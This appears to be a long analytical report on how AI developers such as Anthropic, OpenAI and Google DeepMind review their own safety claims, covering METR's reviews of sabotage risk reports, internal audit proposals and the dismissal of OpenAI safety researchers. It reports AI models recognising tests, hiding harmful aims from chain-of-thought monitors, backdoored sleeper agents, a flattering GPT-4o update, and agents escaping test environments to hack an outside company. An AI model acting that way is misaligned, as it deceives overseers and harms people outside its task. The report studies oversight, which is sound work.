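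OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained more formal authority when the company reorganised in October 2025 under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee now belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and it can halt a release that the Preparedness Framework would allow. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, is a professor of computer science. Its part-time directors can use this power only if they learn of a problem in time, and they depend largely on the company's managers to tell them.

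In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before its largest reinforcement-learning runs could continue. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task and is rewarded for success, but it sometimes learns unwanted behaviours that also earn rewards. Reviewing the safety case during training would move the challenge to before the release decision, by which time the company has already spent the money and promised customers a product. It would also put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. How much this adds depends on who may reject the safety case. If the executive who wants the model also judges the argument for it, the requirement may not change any decisions, even though it will improve the documentation.

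### Google DeepMind's separate testers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, keeps some of its test questions secret from the developers who build its models. Developers test a model many times during training. If they see the same questions each time, they can improve the answers to those questions without making the model much safer in general. A group outside the development team therefore runs separate tests, which Google calls assurance evaluations, before release. The developers learn only the main findings. Schuett also describes this practice.

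According to the 2025 model card for Gemma 3, a public summary of the model's properties and tests, the results go to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council when it reviews a release. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that specialist red teams also manually try to bypass the safeguards on Google's Gemini models.

The arrangement resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, where engineering colleges repeated some of the auditors' readings. It should catch a development team that has trained its model to pass familiar tests. However, the separate testers also work for Google, and their tests can detect only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include.

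Two councils at Google DeepMind consider broader questions. Senior executives lead the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and products against the company's published AI principles. Schuett thought it dealt mostly with ethics rather than with managing every kind of risk. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, these councils could review the company's plan for a model that was nearing a dangerous level of ability. The September 2025 version called for a safety case to be reviewed before a model that had reached such a level was released to the public, and before some large internal uses. Google hasn't disclosed how often either council has rejected a plan,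 or whether the board of Alphabet, its parent company, hears about disagreements.

### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have published less about who challenges their safety claims. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, internal and sometimes outside experts assess catastrophic risks. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more tests, or requires more safeguards. The framework does not provide for a separate team to challenge its assumptions.

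In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI planned to give each risk an "owner" responsible for reducing it. This can stop departments from each leaving a problem to another, but the owner would be judging their own work. Either company may have internal critics it hasn't told the public about. Schuett, who had only public information, allows for the same possibility at the developers he studied.

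### The case for internal audit

Schuett argues that AI developers should adopt internal audit, which most large companies already have. In the usual scheme, the people who make the product are responsible for its risks, and specialists in areas such as security and compliance help them and challenge their work. Internal auditors check whether this arrangement manages risk effectively, and they report to the board, not to management. By Hubinger's account, Anthropic's stress-testing team belongs with the specialists, because its comments go to the chief executive for a decision.

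A board needs its own source of information because most directors work part-time and rely on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. In Schuett's scheme, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account. The directors who dismissed Altman reportedly believed he had withheld important information from them. Schuett does not claim that internal auditors would have prevented the crisis.

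He gives four reasons why a developer's tests might mislead its board:

- Nobody may have tested for a particular ability.
- A model may behave differently in the laboratory from how it behaves in use.
- The people who build a model often test it as well, and they have reasons to play down bad results.
- Most tests record what a model does without explaining why, so a model that could deceive its testers might pass.

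Internal auditors could question how the company chose its tests and attend the meetings where staff interpret the results. They could also try to predict later results from earlier ones to find out how far the tests generalise. Schuett thinks they could also check compliance with the developer's safety policy, because a pause would be very expensive and everyone involved would have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. He would also let employees take their concerns to the auditors.

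Schuett cites studies in other industries that link internal audit to better financial results, stronger controls and less fraud. These links do not show how much of the benefit comes from the auditors, since well-run companies may also be more likely to have good auditors. The same doubt applies to the earlier comparison between banks with strong risk officers and banks with weak ones.

Schuett also sets out three limitations. Auditors slow things down and annoy people. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods. Correcting them might have taken more weeks or months. He adds that a delay can be in the company's interest. Alphabet, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

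The second limitation is capture. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them, so Schuett recommends using outside auditors as well. The third is that the results depend on auditors being able and willing to find fault, and few people know both AI and auditing. He suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing, and giving both groups AI tools. Such tools may not yet be good judges of safety work. Kumari reports that when Anthropic tested a model's assessments of safety research proposals in August 2026, the model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often experienced researchers agree with one another.

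### Designing an audit department

Schuett left open how a developer would set up internal audit in practice. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, discuss how to choose what to audit, whom to employ, how often to audit, and what the auditors may see.

An auditor can examine the models, the systems around them, such as monitoring and protection against theft, or how the company makes decisions. Audits of models provide the most direct evidence of danger, but are expensive and soon out of date, because people keep finding new ways round safeguards. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay relevant for longer, but can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. It had documented risks and procedures for handling incidents, but in 2017 attackers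 got in through a known weakness that nobody had fixed.

A company's own employees understand its systems and can see secret material with less risk of leaks, but outsiders may not believe their findings. An outside firm looks more independent, although it may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer to combine the two, with a chief auditor on staff who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs and could keep the most sensitive material from them. They also warn against moving people straight from a safety team into audit, where they might have to judge safeguards they had recently designed.

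Annual audits are normal in other industries, but AI developers change a lot within a year. Gomez and colleagues describe how Anthropic's picture of cyberattacks changed in 2025. In August the company reported attacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November it had disclosed a campaign in which the model did 80 to 90% of the work. Auditing everything every quarter would exhaust the staff who answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual audits for stable areas, more frequent ones for the greatest dangers, and quick reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after an incident. Software could also check some controls continuously.

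The auditors' access could range from organisation charts and written policies to internal reports, interviews, computer logs and code. More technical access makes an audit more reliable but increases the risk of a leak. A company can limit that risk by letting auditors read sensitive material only in a secure room or for a short time.

None of the five developers is publicly known to have internal auditors who examine its claims about frontier AI safety. Schuett found no sign of such auditors in 2024, and late in 2025 Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking the developers' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety policies. Many developers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance. Signatories can choose how to do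 this and need not create an internal audit department.

Alphabet and Meta have internal auditors, as listed companies commonly do, but neither company has said that its auditors examine its frontier safety work. Anthropic may soon need internal auditors too, since it began presenting its planned share offering to investors on 10 November 2026, according to its *Announcements*. The New York Stock Exchange requires companies to have an internal audit function within a year of listing, while Nasdaq has no such rule. Investors will mainly want to know that the accounts are right. Schuett points out that internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, so Anthropic could satisfy a stock exchange without asking them to look at any safety tests.

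### Who may test the doctrine?

The table compares the main internal reviewers on the five elements of independence, using the policies and model cards described above.

| | Anthropic: stress-testing team | OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Google DeepMind: separate testers | Meta: expert reviewers | xAI: risk owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires or appoints them? | Anthropic | OpenAI's leaders | Google | Meta | xAI |
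| Who sets the question? | A broad mandate to find failures in alignment methods and tests | The Preparedness Framework | Undisclosed | Meta's framework | Undisclosed |
| What data can they see? | Reports under review; other access undisclosed | Test results and proposed safeguards | The model and the withheld questions; other access undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Who approves release of their findings? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
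| Who receives the findings? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and the Trust | Chief executive or a delegate; the board's committee can ask for them | Responsibility and Safety Council; board undisclosed | Leadership team; board undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The row on release is the least informative. Several of these companies publish a great deal of safety research but have not explained who can stop or soften an internal critic's report.

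Anthropic's stress-testing team has the clearest permission to challenge doctrine, since its job is to ask whether passing the company's tests shows that a model is safe. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may also challenge doctrine, because it reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and could object that a threshold is wrong. The board's Safety and Security Committee can act on that objection. At Google DeepMind, the AGI Safety Council's subject is broad enough to include doctrine, but the separate testers work within that doctrine, measuring models against standards that other people have chosen.

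Most other internal testing also stays within the doctrine, including some of the most impressive. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding "jailbreaks", or ways round its safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal on 6 October. It had built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders' attempts between April and September to get past the software that blocks help with biological weapons. This work should make that software harder to defeat, but it does not test whether blocking requests is enough to keep the risk acceptable.

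Researchers without a special mandate sometimes challenge the tests too. Kumari describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper which argues that single-question tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in practice. A model that refuses every question about suicide will score well on refusals but may fail someone who needs help. Other models refuse a harmful request at first but grant it several questions later. The paper recommends testing whole conversations and failing a model that responds inappropriately at any point.

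Internal auditors will stay within the company's doctrine if the board asks them only to check whether staff followed the safety policy. To test the doctrine, they would need permission to report that the company had followed its policy faithfully but that the policy was inadequate.

None of these bodies has a published mandate to question whether its company should be building the most advanced models. Anthropic's stress-testing team comes closest, since it could produce evidence that nobody knows how to make such models safe. But Anthropic's executives could accept that evidence and reply that stopping would only let less careful competitors take the lead. Under the policy, Anthropic's experts set out that argument in the Risk Report, including a comparison with competitors' models and safeguards. When the argument is important to a decision to go ahead, the directors and the Trust must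 approve the report, but nobody has the specific job of arguing the other side first.

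## What has internal challenge changed at AI developers?

Internal critics at AI developers have mostly changed documents. In a few known cases they have also helped to change how a company trains its models, or given it reason to hold back a release. No developer is publicly known to have given up its strategy because of what its own reviewers found. The fullest record comes from Anthropic, which in October 2025 published a report on the dangers of its own models along with two reviews, one by its stress-testing team and one by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do.

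### Two reviews of one report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they started writing. Sabotage here means harmful actions that an AI model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Examples include tampering with safety experiments and corrupting the training data of later models. They presented the work as practice for a type of safety case that Anthropic's policy would require for more capable models, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

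The reviewers could not have stopped the model's release, because Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and finished the main draft for them on 20 August. It published the report on 28 October. Anthropic (2025) explained that no decision under its policy currently depended on the report. Anthropic edited the text in response to the reviews to clarify the existing situation, not to introduce new safeguards.

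Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that their team had all the information the authors had, checked the facts and reanalysed many of the results. METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, but had less freedom to investigate than the internal team. It read the unredacted report and some internal evidence, asked questions in writing and spoke to staff. Bowman recalled that it took several attempts to work out what METR should ask for.

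Both teams accepted the conclusion about the level of risk but criticised some of the reasoning and evidence. Bowman described the internal team's disagreements as being about framing and METR's as being about details. METR was not employed by the developer, so its agreement suggests that the internal team was not simply pleasing its employer. But METR received a draft of the internal review soon after it began its own, and the agreement would be stronger evidence if METR had reached a verdict before reading that draft.

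### What METR objected to

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each objection as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection would probably have changed the risk report's main conclusion, and METR had none. An earlier draft of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections, while the published version contains 9 and 3. The total fell by 11, but Anthropic may have settled a different number because METR also added some new objections.

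The most important correction concerned the "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic's staff and software check this text for signs of bad intentions, so it matters whether training has discouraged the model from revealing them. Anthropic first told METR that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. Anthropic's staff had misunderstood one another on this point and discovered it only because METR asked.

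The internal reviewers had better access than METR, but an outsider's question exposed the mistake. This fits Richard Shryock's argument for challengers who do not share the experts' preconceptions.

On METR's recommendation, Anthropic also gave the public a summary of some evidence it had removed about how far Opus 4 differed from earlier models. METR judged the remaining cuts reasonable because they mostly protected commercial secrets or information that people might misuse.

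Three significant objections remained when both documents came out:

- Opus 4 might not reveal harmful aims in its written reasoning, so the absence of such signs was less reassuring than Anthropic thought.
- Opus 4 might recognise when it was in a test, which would make its good behaviour there less informative.
- For some kinds of sabotage, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of carrying them out.

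The objection about tests challenges Anthropic's doctrine, and so does one of METR's minor objections. Anthropic had checked its auditing methods on a model with a planted fault, and the auditors had found it. METR replied that the fault was so common and easy to trigger that finding it was weak evidence that the auditors would catch a subtle one.

None of this changed METR's view of the overall risk, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews but did not accept every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they chose to publish instead of waiting. While METR was still working on its review, two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had shown signs of recognising tests. Anthropic conceded that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of the assessments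 it had relied on, and that it might have to redesign many of its methods.

### The same objections in 2026

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. It again let the stress-testing team and its technical staff read the passages cut from the public version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was "uncertain" about one of the report's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. In 2025 METR had at least mostly agreed with every main claim.

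METR's two major disagreements in 2026 were on subjects it had raised four months earlier.

| Subject | METR in October 2025 | METR on the Opus 4.6 report |
|---|---|---|
| Models that recognise tests | Anthropic was too confident that this had not distorted its results | Major disagreement: Anthropic had not analysed the effect in depth |
| Upper limits on a model's abilities | Anthropic should develop ways to establish them for much longer tasks | Major disagreement: the main evidence was a small survey of employees |
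| Predictions made in advance | Anthropic should make more of them | Anthropic had still made few that results could refute |

Anthropic had published the criticism but was still relying on evidence with much the same weaknesses. Four months is a short time to develop new methods, and some of METR's advice in 2025 was about future models. But Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4, whose limited ability had been one of the main reasons for not worrying about it.

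METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is useful, but it existed only because Anthropic had released the model before METR finished, so a review that relies on it can't help a company decide whether to release a model.

METR also withdrew or downgraded some objections after private correspondence with Anthropic. For example, it had been concerned that Anthropic's training tasks might reward models for seeking power. Anthropic told METR more about an automated scan of the tasks, which had failed to run on 4% of them, though people had done a basic check of those. Anthropic also admitted that its method for one sabotage test had problems, which had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR a little less worried about that test, but a little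 more worried about mistakes in the others. Anthropic had put neither of these facts in its report, and readers learned of them from METR.

Anthropic then revised the report. METR (2026) reviewed the 3 March revision separately, expected the public text to change to match it, and advised readers to use the review of the original. Someone who reads only the final text would not see how much the reviewers had to ask for.

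### Reports on the whole company

In February 2026 Anthropic also published its first risk report on the company as a whole, *Risk Report* (2026), as its rewritten policy required. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from sabotage and from familiar chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible, from automated research as very low, and from novel weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society.

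METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research, which deals with models that might rapidly speed up progress in AI and other technical fields. It again wrote two reviews, the second covering changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public text later. It also saw a draft of an internal review, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The scope of its work did not include the cost-benefit conclusion, which is much closer to the company's core belief than any estimate of what a model can do.

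Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, raised two of the four ratings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by a security blogger, notes that neither went above "low". The rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted to reflect its uncertainty after a series of incidents. METR had twice warned that parts of the evidence were weaker than Anthropic thought. That criticism may have made the company more willing to change this rating, but the incidents seem to have been the immediate cause.

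The rating for familiar chemical or biological weapons rose after Anthropic disclosed that it had missed, for eleven months, a gap in the filters that block help with making such weapons. This kind of mistake is hard to catch by reviewing an argument, because a reviewer can spend weeks on whether a filter is good enough without learning that it isn't switched on.

Anthropic also tried using a model to review that report. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began with a warning about the model's conflict of interest. A model can compare a draft with far more internal records than a person could read. But it is not independent, because the developer trained it, set its question and controlled what it could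 see. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review instead, but the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not used this power.

### Safeguards and delayed releases

Anthropic's clearest change after a review was to move away from training that might discourage a model from showing harmful reasoning, a pressure METR asked about. It made the change with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely more on reading that reasoning, but it did not adopt a strict rule against such training. Bowman and colleagues credit the change to the drafting of the report and to both review teams, without separating their contributions. METR can't have been the only cause, because Sonnet 4.5 came out nearly six weeks after METR's official review began, and Anthropic had probably done much of the training before the review started.

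The authors also found problems while writing the report. They had to get information from hundreds of people to establish who would notice if a model misbehaved and how quickly those responsible would respond. Bowman mentioned a fault in file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter for two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe. He said Anthropic should fix it, but didn't say whether it had.

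The evidence about releases is better at OpenAI, where testers' doubts have become public in three cases. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic dangers into one week that May, to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. Staff received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. One person told the paper the company had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI denied cutting corners, and a member of the team responsible said a week had been enough to finish the tests, though it was not the best way to do them.

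The Wall Street Journal later reported that a further analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated persuasion as a medium risk, the highest level its policy permitted for a release. Whichever account is right, nobody had to overrule the testers in May, because the schedule left them too little time to establish whether they had an objection.

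In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed foolish or harmful ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days and admitted in a public account on 2 May that the launch had been the wrong decision.

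OpenAI had some excuse for releasing the update despite its testers' unease. None of its tests before release measured flattery, and the testers had not identified flattery as the problem, so the company was weighing an unexplained impression against good test results. A sponsor who rejects a criticism should usually be able to name the step in the argument that fails, but here the testers had offered only a reason to look further. A short delay to find out what was bothering them would have done OpenAI much less harm than withdrawing the update in public. The company promised afterwards to treat problems of personality and honesty as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

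In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. This is the strongest public evidence that an internal finding can stop a developer from selling a finished model.

The reason the finding was enough is less clear. The testers of GPT-6.1 Astra had identified a particular fault, which the testers in 2025 had not. OpenAI was also under pressure after several incidents in which its models had escaped from their test environments, so its leaders had recently seen what such a fault could do. A similar result from a year with fewer such incidents would be better evidence of the testers' own influence.

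### Will the team question the company's strategy?

Hubinger, posting as evhub, invited criticism of Anthropic on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. He said one of his team's core responsibilities was to find places where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake. One commenter thought it plausible that the team would never really challenge the core beliefs behind the company's strategy.

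The commenter's example was the team's best-known early work. As Hubinger explained in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team trained "sleeper agent" models to put security flaws into code when the date appeared to be the following year. It then gave them ordinary safety training, which failed to remove the behaviour. The finding was bad news for anyone who relied on that training, but it supported Anthropic's existing plans. The company was already investing heavily in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and the commenter believed it had always expected to need other methods. The Air Force had a similar reason to welcome RAND's warning about its bombers, which strengthened the case for more radar and bases.

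According to the commenter, two kinds of result would threaten Anthropic's plans. One would show that interpretability has serious limits, for instance when the model under study is deceptive. The other would show that AI systems doing alignment research make subtle mistakes that people rarely catch, which matters because Anthropic hopes to hand much of this research to AI. The commenter also thought that Anthropic in practice treated its models as very unlikely (3%, for example) to be scheming, that is, secretly pursuing aims of their own. Strong evidence against that belief might change the company substantially.

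Hubinger had warned that he would read every answer but probably reply to none, to avoid revealing anything private. He also wrote that people were welcome to say Anthropic should shut down, but that he had heard this before and it would not be very useful to him. Giving less weight to familiar proposals is sensible if the aim is to collect new ideas, but shutting down is the most direct challenge to Anthropic's strategy, and it could still be right even though he had heard it before.

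The nearest thing to a reply is Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025 and adapted from a document he had written for Anthropic's staff about a month earlier. He thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned", though with some issues, but argued that the hard part of the problem was still to come. He thanked several colleagues for comments and discussion, including Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and at the time its Responsible Scaling Officer. Hubinger, as head of the stress-testing team, could therefore tell senior colleagues and then the public that the company had not solved its central technical problem, which is more freedom than Google's researchers had in 2020.

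The essay does not settle the objection, because Anthropic's leaders have long said that alignment may turn out to be very hard, and they give this as a reason to have a careful company at the front of AI development. An internal critic who makes the problem look harder can therefore also strengthen the argument for the strategy. To challenge the strategy, the team would have to argue that Anthropic's presence at the front makes the danger worse, for example by speeding up its competitors. Experiments on models can't answer that question, because it is as much about markets and governments as about models.

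Anthropic did give up one smaller piece of doctrine. It had expected to defend its models with three largely independent arguments: that a model could not carry out catastrophic sabotage, that it would not want to, and that the company would catch it if it tried. Bowman explained that this did not work for a real model. Without monitoring, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". Staff could not rule out rare lapses in a model's behaviour, and neither Anthropic nor its rivals had all the monitoring they would need. Anthropic replaced the three arguments with several dozen smaller claims and separate analyses of the nine routes to catastrophe. The change affects how Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough, not whether it should build them, and it came mainly from the authors' own attempt to make that argument.

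Another proposal in the LessWrong discussion was that the critics should write their own "risk case", which the developers would have to answer. METR had organised its review around the claims and routes in Anthropic's report, but it has said that outsiders should make their own assessments as well as check developers' claims. A risk case would be a form of structured debate, which brought out assumptions better than devil's advocacy did in the 1986 experiment with business students.

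### What the public record leaves out

Published reviews probably exaggerate how often reviewers and developers agree, because a developer that expected a damaging verdict could avoid asking for a review, and the public might never know it had considered one. METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating of sabotage risk both times. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low, which is plausible given the models' abilities. Most developers have published nothing comparable, so Anthropic's experience may not be typical.

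The terms of access can also affect what outside reviewers write. METR worked on the 2025 review under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the text before publication. METR reports that Anthropic made no changes and that the check did not affect its conclusions or tone. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), also by METR, acknowledges that earlier agreements with companies had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. The agreements for the 2026 report had no such condition. A company may never use its power to withhold approval, but an analyst who will need its permission again next year has a reason to write cautiously.

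In 2025, METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses to METR's questions, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. METR warned that its methods would not stop a developer trying to game the review.

The OpenAI cases are biased differently. Outsiders learned about the GPT-4o tests from unhappy insiders, and about the testers' doubts in 2025 because the update failed in public. When a tester persuades an engineer to fix a model before anyone has announced a launch date, newspapers have nothing to report. Internal critics may therefore win many more small arguments than have been reported.

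Secrecy is less likely to explain why there are no known changes of strategy. If a developer stopped building more powerful models because of an internal finding, customers, investors and rivals would notice, although the company might give another reason. An internal challenge that leaders heard and rejected would be much easier to hide. METR's count of its objections to the pilot report, before and after Anthropic's revisions, gives outsiders some idea of what its criticism achieved. They have no such count for objections that a developer's own staff raise before a release.

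## What happens to AI developers' staff who dissent, and what protects them?

Staff objections inside AI developers rarely become public, so most of what outsiders know is about people who resigned or lost their jobs. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three believe it punished them for speaking out about safety and for working with outside researchers.

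### What the three had argued for

Korbak and Balesni were known for their work on the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written before the two joined OpenAI, described this text as a fragile opportunity for safety, because developers could lose it by building models that do more of their thinking internally. Wang was a co-author, as were Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, two of OpenAI's most senior researchers.

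A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel that included Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

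By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then gave Greenblatt a copy from which he had removed company secrets.

Korbak's dispute was about how much access outsiders should get. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR investigate and made Korbak METR's main technical contact. Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

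Wang, a programme manager, thought the whole industry was moving too fast. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, she was one of more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies who signed an open letter in July calling for slower development. Her two colleagues credit her with coining the word "pacing" for the idea.

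### The leak investigation

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the article "confused", but he was worried about the same danger. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that he warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

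OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. By Balesni's account, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

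OpenAI has explained its reasons only in general terms. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI told NPR that the violations went beyond the three researchers' work with an outside evaluator. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described. They added that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally kept employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

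The researchers say nobody gave them a written explanation. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR had been his job (his post is printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says he heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets.

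Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says the company gave her the access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she immediately told the executive. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so the public still doesn't know what Wang is supposed to have done wrong.

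All three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with directors and senior executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, to honour its promise to admit outside evaluators, and to let safety staff talk freely to researchers elsewhere. They also warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR.

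OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that they agreed about monitoring and outside evaluators. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, but thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

### What remains unproven

OpenAI has published no evidence that any of the three passed on a secret, and the three can't easily prove that they didn't. Messages that no longer exist can't be used as evidence either way. Korbak says disappearing messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley.

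OpenAI's position is understandable, because the design of its models is among its most valuable secrets. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, but Anthropic's employees still may not tell them about model architectures. If an employee discusses models with an outsider in disappearing private messages, the employer cannot check what the employee disclosed. OpenAI's leaders also say they had supported the three and welcomed their arguments, and Pachocki had publicly shared their main worry.

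On the other side, OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR and, by Balesni's account, had authorised his conversations with Greenblatt. It gave no written reasons for the dismissals. The researchers had also been pressing for things that could cost the company money. A leader may sincerely want models to stay open to monitoring and still not want a commitment that rules out a more powerful design. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Balesni's claim on X that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, but he has not published evidence of that motive.

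Both accounts could be partly true. Anyone looking for a leak starts with the people who talk most to outsiders, and on a safety team those are often the people pressing hardest for change. A company that enforces its confidentiality rules with no wish to punish dissent could still catch mostly dissenters. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was known for his concern about safety, over an alleged leak in April 2024. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

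It would help to know how OpenAI has treated staff who used Signal in the same way for ordinary business, such as talking to a supplier. If it only warned them, the information rules would look like a pretext for dismissing the safety researchers. The researchers' case would be much weaker if OpenAI had dismissed those staff too.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Altman related questions in a letter of 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November. They also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during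 tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

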